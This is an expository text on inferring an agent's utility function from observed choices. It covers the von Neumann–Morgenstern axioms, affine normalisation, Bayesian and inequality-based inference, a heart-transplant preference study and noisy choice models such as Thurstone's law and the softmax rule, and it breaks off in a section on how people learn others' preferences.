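# Inferring another agent's utility function from its choices

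## What a utility function says about an agent

People often have to infer what someone wants from what they do. A travel agent who has booked three trips for a client knows something about which fourth trip to suggest. An economist can estimate how much commuters value their time by recording which of them pay to use a faster road. The observer may be a person or a machine, and may want to predict the observed agent's next choice or make it for them. The usual mathematical tool is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

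An observer cannot arrive at a single utility function for two reasons. A record of choices usually fits several accounts of what the agent wants. Even an observer who knew exactly what the agent wants could represent it with many different sets of numbers, just as the same temperature can be recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. More evidence helps the observer choose between the accounts, but not between the sets of numbers that represent the same account.

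### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, in as much detail as the agent cares about. Suppose there are three outcomes: a week by the sea (A), a week in the mountains (B) and a week at home (C). The agent likes A best and C least. An observer who only sees the agent choose between holidays it is sure to get will learn only this order. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 2, 1 both express it for A, B and C.

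To find out whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C, the observer has to see the agent choose under risk. A lottery is a gamble that gives each outcome a stated probability, such as a 30% chance of the sea and a 70% chance of staying at home. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1, and a lottery can have other lotteries as prizes. The agent's preference relation is its ranking of all lotteries, ties included. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which such a ranking amounts to a comparison of averages. A common modern version has four axioms, which hold for any lotteries L, M and N:

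- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
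- Independence: whatever lottery N is, and whatever probability p above zero one picks, the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if it likes "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as much as "M with probability p, otherwise N".

An agent that obeys all four is a VNM agent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, is that a ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

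EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Independence has to hold in both directions, as it does in *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) goes only from preferences between L and M to preferences between the gambles that contain them, which is too weak. For example, an agent with two possible outcomes might regard any chance of the better one, however small, as just as good as certainty. This agent satisfies the one-way axiom and the other three, but no utility function fits its preferences. A 1% chance and a 100% chance of the better outcome would need the same expected utility, which is impossible unless the two outcomes are equally good.

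People do not always obey the axioms. The best-known example is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person can have either $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100 and nothing on ticket 1. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and here many of the same people go for the $2,500. In terms of expected utility, after cancelling what the two options share, the first preference means that 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0). The second preference gives the same inequality with the sign reversed, so an observer who takes both choices at face value cannot find a utility function that fits them.

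If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the completeness axiom holds automatically, since the agent always chooses something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On that view completeness can fail, because a person may have no settled judgement about two very different options. An observer who sees only the choices cannot easily tell whether one reflects such a judgement or was arbitrary.

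The theorem also doesn't tell us what goes on inside the agent. A VNM agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, but it need not calculate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports an objection from several philosophers that the same agent can be described in other ways, for instance as someone who fails to maximise expected utility and whose beliefs break the laws of probability. This hardly matters for prediction, provided the description gets the choices right, but someone who means to act for the agent has more reason to care.

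### Choosing the zero and the unit

How would an observer find the numbers? Frank Ramsey suggested a method in 1926 that von Neumann and Morgenstern later took up. Set the utility of the best outcome at u(A) = 1 and that of the worst at u(C) = 0. Then offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. When p is close to 1 the agent takes the gamble, and when p is close to 0 it takes B. Somewhere between lies a probability at which it does not mind which it gets. At that point B and the gamble must have the same expected utility, so

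u(B) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The utility of the middle outcome, B, is the probability of A at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble between A and C. If that probability is 3/4, as in the encyclopedia's holiday example, then u(B) = 3/4, and B's utility is three quarters of the way from C's to A's.

The observer's choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If C has a utility of 1 and A has a utility of 5, the same indifference puts B at 4, still three quarters of the way from C to A. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any constant b and any a greater than 0. This change is called a positive affine transformation. Because probabilities sum to 1, the expected value of au + b is a × EU(L) + b for every lottery L, so the transformation cannot change which lottery has the largest expected utility.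 The theorem also includes the converse, that any two utility functions representing the same VNM agent are positive affine transformations of each other.

Infinitely many utility functions correspond to the same preference relation. Each one is called a representative of that relation, and a rule for choosing one, such as assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, is called a normalisation.

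What survives the change of numbers is the ratio between differences in utility. In

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

the constant b drops out of each difference and the factor a cancels between top and bottom. With the numbers above, the ratio is 3/4 on both scales. It makes sense to say that the step from C up to B is three times the step from B up to A. It makes no sense to say that A is worth five times as much as C, which is true with one set of numbers and false with another, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10.

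These ratios distinguish a VNM utility function from a mere ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility has the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. Leaving the umbrella is a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. Under the first utilities, the walker would need a 50% chance of the best outcome to be indifferent between such a gamble and taking the umbrella, so 40% is too low. Under the second, a one-in-three chance would be enough for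 indifference, so the walker prefers the gamble. The two sets of utilities therefore represent different preferences, and no positive affine transformation turns one into the other.

The ratios describe which gambles a person will accept, but don't by themselves show how much pleasure the outcomes bring. Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. On the utility scale, $40 is then halfway between nothing and $100, but the first $40 may or may not bring as much pleasure as the next $60. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may both put B three quarters of the way from C to A, and agree about every other lottery too, even though one has always dreamed of going to the seaside and the other considers it only the least bad option. Normalising their utilities in the same way would give them identical numbers, but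 would not make their holidays equally important to them.

The observer has more to learn when there are more outcomes. Two of the utilities only set the zero and the unit, so n outcomes leave n − 2 free numbers. Three holidays leave one, and ten leave eight. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, point out that this count grows quickly when outcomes combine several features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 outcomes and 1,022 free numbers. If utility were a sum with one term for each feature, nine free numbers would be enough.

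But that saving depends on a strong assumption about the agent. In an example from Bacchus and Grove, an agent assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A lottery in which all four outcomes are equally likely has an expected utility of 2. A lottery split evenly between both and neither has an expected utility of 2.5, even though each lottery gives a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth. The agent prefers to have the two goods together, and an observer who modelled its utility as a sum of separate values for health and wealth would miss this.

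### Several hypotheses about one agent

So far the observer could ask about any gamble and get an exact answer, but usually there is only a record of the choices the agent happened to face. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to expected utility, describes Robert, a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and he never faces one in between. His record fits both an administrator who will pay up to $510,000 per life and one who will pay up to $590,000, though only the second would accept an option at $550,000.

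Each preference relation that the observer thinks the agent may have is a hypothesis. Bayes' rule is the standard way to keep track of several at once. The observer gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h), which expresses how plausible it was before the choices came in, and then multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that an agent with those preferences would have made those choices. Dividing by the total over all hypotheses makes the results sum to 1:

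P(h | choices) = P(choices | h) × P(h) / Σ P(choices | h′) × P(h′)

In the example of the three holidays, where A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, suppose the observer considers three values for B's utility, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent turns down a coin flip between A and C and takes B. An agent that never makes mistakes does this only if B's utility is above 0.5, so the likelihoods are 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two in the same three-to-two ratio as before, because the choice was certain under both. A gamble between A and C with a 75% chance of A would distinguish them, but one with a 95% chance would not, since the agent would take it under either hypothesis.

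Suppose the observer takes the hypothesis that B is at 0.6 and multiplies every utility by ten, so that C, B and A are at 0, 6 and 10. The agent it describes still takes B over the coin flip and the 75% gamble over B. The likelihood is therefore the same, and so is the probability after the choice. No record of error-free choices, however long, can favour one equivalent utility function over another, because they all predict the same behaviour. Arbital likewise notes that multiplying an agent's utilities by 2, or by 9.2, leaves its outward behaviour unchanged.

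When an observer already knows a single agent's preferences, it doesn't matter which of the utility functions representing them the observer uses, because they all give the same predictions and advice. The choice can matter when a calculation uses the size of the utilities as well as their ranking. If the agent makes mistakes that become rarer as the gap in utility grows, the unit of utility affects the likelihood. The choice can also matter if the observer assigns prior probabilities to utility functions instead of preference relations. And if someone who is uncertain between two hypotheses about the agent's preferences acts for the agent by averaging their utilities, multiplying one function by ten gives that hypothesis ten times the influence. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014), a technical note on uncertainty about preferences, argues that an observer learning the utility function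 of another VNM agent has no canonical grounds for calling the agent's preferences stronger under one hypothesis than under another.

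## What error-free choices rule out and what they leave open

### Choices as inequalities

In the earlier example of three holidays, the week by the sea (A) has utility 1 and the week at home (C) has utility 0. The observer wants to know u(B), the utility of the week in the mountains, but can't ask the agent for its point of indifference and has to work from choices. If the agent takes B over a coin flip between A and C, then u(B) ≥ 0.5. If the agent then takes an 80% chance of A (and otherwise C) over B, then u(B) ≤ 0.8. Together, the two choices rule out only the values below 0.5 and above 0.8. The endpoints remain possible because an indifferent agent may pick either option.

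The same thing works for any pair of lotteries. Suppose the agent picks L, which gives outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ, when it could have had M, which gives oᵢ with probability qᵢ. Then

(p₁ − q₁)u(o₁) + (p₂ − q₂)u(o₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)u(oₙ) ≥ 0.

Each error-free choice gives a linear inequality in the unknown utilities, because the observer knows the probabilities. The inequality rules out every utility function on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible functions. The functions that remain after all the choices make up the feasible set.

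Adding a fourth holiday, a city break (D) that the agent likes no more than A and no less than C, gives two unknowns, u(B) and u(D), whose possible values fill a square. If the agent prefers a coin flip between B and C to the city break, then 0.5u(B) ≥ u(D). This choice reduces the square to a triangle with a quarter of its area. If two utility functions lie in the triangle, so does their average. The same is true of the feasible set however many such choices the observer adds, so the set can shrink but does not break into separate pieces.

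An observer who can pick the questions can narrow the range for u(B) quickly. If u(B) is known to lie between 0.5 and 0.8, the best gamble to offer against B has a 65% chance of A, because either answer halves the range. Starting from a range of 0 to 1, k questions chosen this way leave an interval of width 1/2ᵏ, so seven are enough to determine u(B) to within a hundredth.

The observer can often stop sooner. In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska and colleagues (2000) propose asking the question with the highest value of information for the decision at hand, and stopping once the expected loss from acting on current knowledge falls below a set threshold. A travel agent who only has to choose between booking B and a 40% chance of A needs no further questions once she knows that u(B) is above 0.5.

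An observer who merely watches has to make do with the menus that turn up. Robert, the hospital administrator, never faced an option costing between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, and a longer record of the same kind would not have narrowed that gap. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, have an example in which the agent collects a total payoff between 0 and 2. The observer knows the payoffs but not the utility U that the agent attaches to each total, and fixes the scale with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2. The agent can choose between two actions:

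| Total payoff | Probability under the first action | Probability under the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The agent takes the first option. The second has the higher average payoff, 1.4 against 1.35, so the agent is not simply maximising its average payoff. Beyond that, the choice implies only that U(1.5) ≤ ⅔(1 + U(1)). Quite different utility functions meet this condition, such as one with U(1) = 0.4 and U(1.5) = 0.8 and another with U(1) = 1.2 and U(1.5) = 1.4. If the agent is next offered a payoff of 1 for certain or a coin flip between 0 and 2, which has an expected utility of 1, it will flip the coin if it has the first function and take the certain payoff if it has the second.

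Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both explain an agent's behaviour in one environment but have no optimal course of action in common in another, even if only the probabilities or only the payoffs have changed. Data from several environments help, because a utility function then has to explain the behaviour in all of them. An observer who knew everything the agent would be willing to do in every possible environment could identify the normalised utility function exactly. No one will ever observe that much, but the result shows that the ambiguity comes from a lack of variety in the menus and not from a limit on what choices can reveal.

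Without risk, even a very long record of choices reveals only the order of an agent's preferences, as in the holiday example. Lazzati and Metelli have a similar result for their setting, where the agent always prefers a larger total payoff. If nothing in the task depends on chance, the agent takes the path with the largest total whatever its attitude to risk, so a cautious agent and a reckless one behave identically.

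### The utility function that fits everything

A utility function that gives all outcomes the same utility satisfies every inequality of this kind. The probabilities in L and in M both sum to 1, so equal utilities make the left-hand side zero. An agent indifferent between all outcomes could have made any choice, so this explanation fits any set of choices but doesn't help predict them.

Setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 rules out the constant function, but it assumes that the agent prefers A to C. An observer who doesn't know which outcome is best might only require every utility to lie between 0 and 1, which allows the constant function again. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student project at Aalborg University, excludes it by making the inequalities strict, so that the chosen option must have a higher expected utility than the alternatives. However,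 if an agent is indifferent between two options and picks each of them once, the two strict inequalities contradict each other, and the observer has to conclude that the agent changed its mind.

Strict inequalities also allow utility functions that are arbitrarily close to constant, since dividing every utility by a million changes only the unit. To rule these out, the observer also has to fix the unit.

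The constant function matters most when the choices are inconsistent. Suppose the agent picks A over C, then B over an 80% chance of A, and later a 50% chance of A over B. With A at 1 and C at 0, u(B) would have to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.5, which is impossible. If the observer drops the normalisation and allows ties, there is a solution, but only with A, B and C all equal, so a single slip is enough to leave only the constant function. The LessWrong wiki entry *Utility extraction* makes the general point that methods that assume consistency can extract only trivial utility functions from real behaviour, because real behaviour is often inconsistent.

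### Learning from a decision tree

Many choices come in sequence, with chance events in between. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, extended the use of inequalities to this case. They model the choices as a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a decision or chance intervenes, with an outcome at the end of each path. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of smaller components, which are unknown. The observer knows the tree and the probabilities that the agent assigns to the chance events, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The observer also assumes that the agent is not running a similar learning method itself, since the two could otherwise predict each other's predictions for ever. Hansen and colleagues adopt this last assumption from the paper.

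The calculation starts with the last decisions in the tree and works backwards. At a chance event, the expected utility is the average over the branches, weighted by their probabilities. At a decision the observer has seen, the expected utility is that of the branch the agent took. The observer also adds one inequality for each branch the agent passed over. The expected utilities and inequalities stay linear as long as the observer knows what the agent would do at every later decision.

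Usually the observer doesn't know, because events only ever follow one path. Suppose a client turns down the mountains in order to wait for late offers. There is a 50% chance that none will come, in which case the client stays at home. If offers do come, the client will be able to choose between a 60% chance of the sea (and otherwise home) and the city break for certain. In the event no offers come, so nobody finds out which one the client would have taken. With the sea at 1 and home at 0, waiting was worth half the utility of the better offer, and the client's decision to wait implies

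u(B) ≤ 0.5 × max(0.6, u(D)).

The maximum makes this inequality non-linear, and the feasible set is no longer convex. The pairs u(D) = 0, u(B) = 0.3 and u(D) = 1, u(B) = 0.5 both satisfy the inequality, but their average, u(D) = 0.5, u(B) = 0.4, does not.

Chajewska and colleagues get around this by replacing the unknown quantity with bounds. For the branch the agent took, they use an upper bound, which gives each unknown utility the largest weight it has under any of the later options. The first offer gives the sea a weight of 0.6 and the second gives the city break a weight of 1, so the bound is 0.6 + u(D), as though the client could accept both offers at once. The inequality becomes u(B) ≤ 0.3 + 0.5u(D), which is linear again. For the branches the agent passed over, they use a lower bound, which takes the smallest weights. The true utility function always satisfies the relaxed inequalities,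 but so do some functions that could not explain the client's behaviour. If u(D) is 0.5, the client's decision implies that u(B) is at most 0.3, while the relaxed inequality allows values up to 0.55.

The feasible set will normally still contain many utility functions. To choose among them, Chajewska and colleagues take a prior distribution over utility functions as given. When choices are free of error, Bayes' rule restricts the prior to the feasible set and rescales it. The result seldom has a formula when there are many unknowns, so they approximate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of random walk that, in the long run, visits each part of the set in proportion to its probability.

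The observer can predict a new choice by counting how many of the sampled functions give each option the higher utility. Suppose the prior for u(B) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent's choices have narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 0.8. Two thirds of the samples will then lie above 0.6, so the observer assigns a probability of 2/3 to the agent choosing B over a 60% chance of A. The choices determine the ends of the range, but how the probability is spread between them comes entirely from the prior.

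Hansen and colleagues describe a method that builds the same feasible set without a prior. It fits the largest sphere it can inside the set and takes the sphere's centre, which is 0.65 in the one-dimensional example. They reason that the spurious functions let in by the relaxed inequalities probably lie close to the boundaries. They then tried filling in the unobserved decisions with guesses based on the observed ones, so that no inequalities needed relaxing. In their experiments, this approach learned faster and predicted more accurately, whether the agent's preferences stayed the same or changed. However, a wrong guess can exclude the agent's true utility function, which the relaxed inequalities never do.

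### Whether more data always help

With three holidays and a VNM agent, an observer who keeps asking sensible questions ends up close to the truth, because there is a single unknown number and each good question shrinks its range. The observer can fail to get close when there is a continuum of options and they assume less about the agent.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, give a simple counterexample. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent always prefers the larger one. The observer asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, one pair at a time, so that each pair eventually comes up. The observer also knows that the agent's preference is continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change in the options never reverses a strict preference. The full infinite list of answers would determine the agent's preference exactly. Yet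 after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference still fits all of them and ranks 0 strictly above 1.

This is because a utility function can rise steadily between the smallest and largest fractions the observer has asked about, as the answers require, and still rise steeply from the smallest fraction to 0 and fall steeply from the largest to 1. Further questions push these swings closer to 0 and 1 but never eliminate them. Similar swings can occur between neighbouring fractions in the middle. Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever the agent's real preference, an observer who picks some preference that fits the data after each answer may converge on complete indifference between all the options, which corresponds to a constant utility function.

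Their remedy is monotonicity, the requirement that preferences respect some ordering accepted in advance. For bundles of goods, more of everything is better. For lotteries over money, one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount, and a higher chance for some. Swings like the ones just described violate this requirement. The result assumes that the agent's preference is continuous and monotone, that the options in the questions come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that every pair of those options eventually comes up. Under these and some technical conditions, monotone preferences that fit all the answers so far converge to the agent's own as the answers accumulate. Chambers and colleagues need stronger conditions if the observer takes a choice to show only that the chosen option was at least as good, not that it was strictly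 preferred. Those conditions hold for bundles of goods but exclude some common models of choice under risk.

The observer cannot always assume monotonicity. Nobody can say in advance that a week by the sea is better than a week in the mountains, and Chambers and colleagues give the allocation of school places as a case where it would be unreasonable to expect everyone to agree on a ranking. If the list of outcomes is finite and the observer assumes the four axioms, the independence axiom can take the place of monotonicity. It makes expected utility vary linearly between lotteries, so utility cannot swing between the lotteries the observer has tested.

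Identifying the preference does not guarantee identifying the utility function. *Preference Identification* shows that every estimate of the preference converges, but for utilities it shows only that the observer can select representatives that converge. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) stresses that this problem remains even when the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. An observer might know the agent's preference perfectly from the start and represent it with C at 0 and A at 1, then at 1/2, then at 1/3, and so on. Each of these functions is correct, but their limit assigns 0 to everything, which describes an agent who is indifferent among all the options.

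In this example, using the same normalisation throughout solves the problem. *Recovering Utility* has a more general result for choices between monetary acts, which are options whose payoff depends on which of several possible states of the world is the actual one. If the agent prefers an act that pays more in every state, an observer whose estimates of the preference converge also recovers the components of the utility representation in a wide class of models. For an agent that maximises expected utility by its own probabilities, these components are its beliefs and its utility for money.

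### Forty questions about heart transplants

These theorems describe what happens in the limit, but real people answer a few dozen questions at most. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. Earlier studies of organ allocation typically asked which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, so they asked about results for the system as a whole.

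Each question showed two profiles with figures for six objectives: years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of waiting patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for socio-economically and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel. In one pair, the second profile had higher one-year waiting-list survival (67.4% against 53.5%) and slightly more years of life gained, but a lower transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities (57.2% against 62.6%). Participants could choose either profile or answer that it was too close to call.

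The study assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six objectives, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, which fixes the unit of utility and leaves five free weights. Each answer is then a linear inequality in the weights. Zilberstein and colleagues justify the assumption partly by showing that, without such structure, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

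The assumption also explains how the study's questions could reveal so much without involving gambles. The numbers come from the weighted sum, because the rate at which a person will trade one objective for another reveals the ratio of the objectives' weights. The answers don't reveal attitudes to risk, since a participant whose utility was the square of the weighted sum would have given the same ones.

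The study chose its questions in two phases. In the first, which lasted up to 30 questions, each question split the set of weights that still fitted the answers through its centre. The second phase started with millions of candidate profiles. The participant repeatedly compared a small sample of them, and the method eliminated every candidate that could not be best given the answers. It stopped when the estimated weights were guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.05 of the true ones, provided the answers contained no errors. In simulations with six objectives, random questions had not reached the required accuracy after 250 attempts. Cutting through the centre needed at most about 50, and the two phases together needed fewer.

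Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey. They needed between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The study excluded people who quit partway through, after about eight questions on average, so the results come from the more patient respondents. Their average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the overall transplant rate, 0.10 for the biologically disadvantaged group, 0.09 for the socio-economically disadvantaged group, and 0.04 for distance. Individuals differed a great deal, and the standard deviation of the weight on biologically disadvantaged patients was 0.16, larger than the average weight.

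Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the utility function with the average weights, using historical data from January to March 2019, and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. They compared it with the current US policy, with a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and with the best allocation possible with perfect foresight.

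| | Current policy | Greedy policy | Trained policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Average miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The study's main result is that the current policy achieves 66% of the utility possible with perfect foresight and the trained policy achieves 95%. These percentages depend on where zero utility is set, and adding 1 to every utility would turn the 66% into 89%. A ratio of differences avoids this problem. The trained policy achieves 84% of the improvement over the current policy that perfect foresight would allow, and the greedy policy achieves 77%. Most of the gain therefore comes from taking years of life into account, which the greedy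 policy does without knowing anyone's weights. The elicited weights contribute a smaller part, mostly through higher transplant rates for disadvantaged patients.

After the main survey, Zilberstein and colleagues tested the learned weights on ten more randomly chosen questions per participant. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% after excluding those that were too close to call. Thirteen participants had also explained their answers in words, so the researchers tried language models that read those explanations as well. For these participants, the weighted sum predicted 82.3% of the answers and the best language-model method predicted 79.2%. The difference of four answers out of 130 is too small to show that the weighted sum is better, but there is no sign that it misses much of the information in the explanations.

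The wrong predictions mostly involved profiles that the learned weights rated nearly equal. When the study counted a prediction as wrong only if the weights put the rejected profile ahead by more than 0.1, accuracy rose to 93.6%, again excluding answers that were too close to call. Small errors in the weights could produce this pattern, and so could people making more mistakes when the options are close. An observer who treated every choice as error-free could not allow for such mistakes, so a single one in the main survey would have led the observer to rule out the correct weights.

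## Noisy choices and the unit of utility

### People contradict themselves

An observer can find out how common such mistakes are by asking the same question more than once. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of money gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and a large share of them gave different answers to the same question. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, a later experimental paper, lists at least six studies of risky gambles that replicated the result. Question order is known to influence choices, so it could have caused the inconsistency. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) controlled the order in two experiments, reported in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, and found that matching it had no effect. With repetition, people's choices became more consistent with their earlier ones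 but came no closer to favouring the gamble with the higher average payoff.

An observer who assumes error-free choice has to read every reversal as exact indifference, and enough of them leave only the constant utility function.

The smallest fix is to assume that the agent picks the worse option at a fixed rate, say one time in ten. A surprising choice then counts against a hypothesis without ruling it out. But a fixed rate implies that mistakes are equally common whether one option is far better or the two are nearly equal. The heart-transplant survey suggests otherwise, since most of the wrong predictions there came from near-ties.

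### Two rules for noisy choice

Psychologists had met the same pattern in experiments on perception. When people compare two weights or two shades of grey, there is no sharp point at which the difference becomes noticeable. The share of correct answers rises gradually as the difference grows, as Thurstone pointed out in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*. In 1927 he turned this into a rule that also covers things with no physical scale, such as the quality of handwriting. According to Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the quality a judge perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next. It follows a normal distribution around a typical value S, with a standard deviation σ. The judge prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment, so

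P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)),

where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the simplest case, which Thurstone numbers Case V, the spreads are equal and the fluctuations are independent, and the denominator is √2 × σ. A specimen that wins 84% of its comparisons with another then lies about 1.4σ above it, because Φ(1) is 0.84.

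To apply this idea to an agent choosing between lotteries, suppose that it picks the option with the largest value of EU(i) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error. Normal errors give Thurstone's rule. A different distribution gives a simpler formula. Let the errors be independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e^(−βx)). Write t for e^(−βεᵢ), which then has density e^(−t). Option j loses to option i if εⱼ is below εᵢ + EU(i) − EU(j), and for a given t this has probability exp(−t × e^(β(EU(j) − EU(i)))). Multiplying these probabilities together for all the rivals of i, and averaging over t, gives

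P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t × Σⱼ e^(β(EU(j) − EU(i)))) dt = 1 / Σⱼ e^(β(EU(j) − EU(i))),

where the sum includes i itself. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(β × EU(i)) turns this into the softmax choice rule:

P(i) = exp(β × EU(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β × EU(j)).

The number β is the agent's sensitivity. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best option. With two options, the agent picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in expected utility. If β is 5, this probability is 62% for a gap of 0.1, 82% for a gap of 0.3 and 99.3% for a gap of 1.

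Economists call this the logit model. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce first derived the formula in 1959 (Train 2010, *Logit*). He assumed that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what other options are available, and he didn't mention errors. That assumption can fail. Jern, Lucas and Kemp repeat a standard example in which a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, then under the softmax rule the chance of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3, though the commuter has no new reason to leave the car at home. An observer using the rule who then saw the commuter drive would overestimate how much the commuter likes driving.

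The softmax and Thurstone rules give similar probabilities except when the agent almost always chooses one option. Suppose an agent takes A over B 60% of the time and C over D 99.9% of the time. The utility gap between C and D is 17 times the gap between A and B under the softmax rule, but 12 times under Thurstone's. Both rules also assume something the four axioms don't, since the axioms don't cover mistakes. They assume that the utility differences revealed by choices between gambles also determine how often the agent makes mistakes.

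### An update that allows for mistakes

Take the earlier example of an agent that chooses the week in the mountains (B) over a coin flip between the sea (utility 1) and home (utility 0). Assuming error-free choice, the observer gave the three hypotheses about B probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. With the softmax rule and β = 5, the calculation goes as follows:

| Utility of B | Prior | Gap between B and the coin flip | Probability of choosing B | Prior × probability | Posterior |
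|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.187 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.881 | 0.176 | 0.35 |

The first hypothesis is still possible, because an agent that slightly preferred the coin flip would take B about a quarter of the time. The other two are no longer in a three-to-two ratio, since a larger gap makes the choice more probable. If the agent makes the same choice again, the posterior probabilities become 0.12, 0.38 and 0.50. Under the error-free model, the second choice would not have changed the probabilities.

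One careless answer to an easy question can still distort the inference badly. If β is 10 and the gap is 1, the softmax rule gives the worse option a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so choosing it by mistake multiplies the odds against the true hypothesis by up to 22,000. A common safeguard is to assume that the person follows the softmax rule 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random, which gives each of two options a probability of at least 5%. The same mistake then multiplies the odds by no more than 19. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this variant, which researchers have used when training AI systems on people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour.

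### How people read each other's choices

People also infer each other's utilities from choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether Bayes' rule combined with the softmax rule describes how they do it. In their model, the utility of a bag of sweets is the sum of the utilities of the sweets in it. The prior for each sweet's utility is a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

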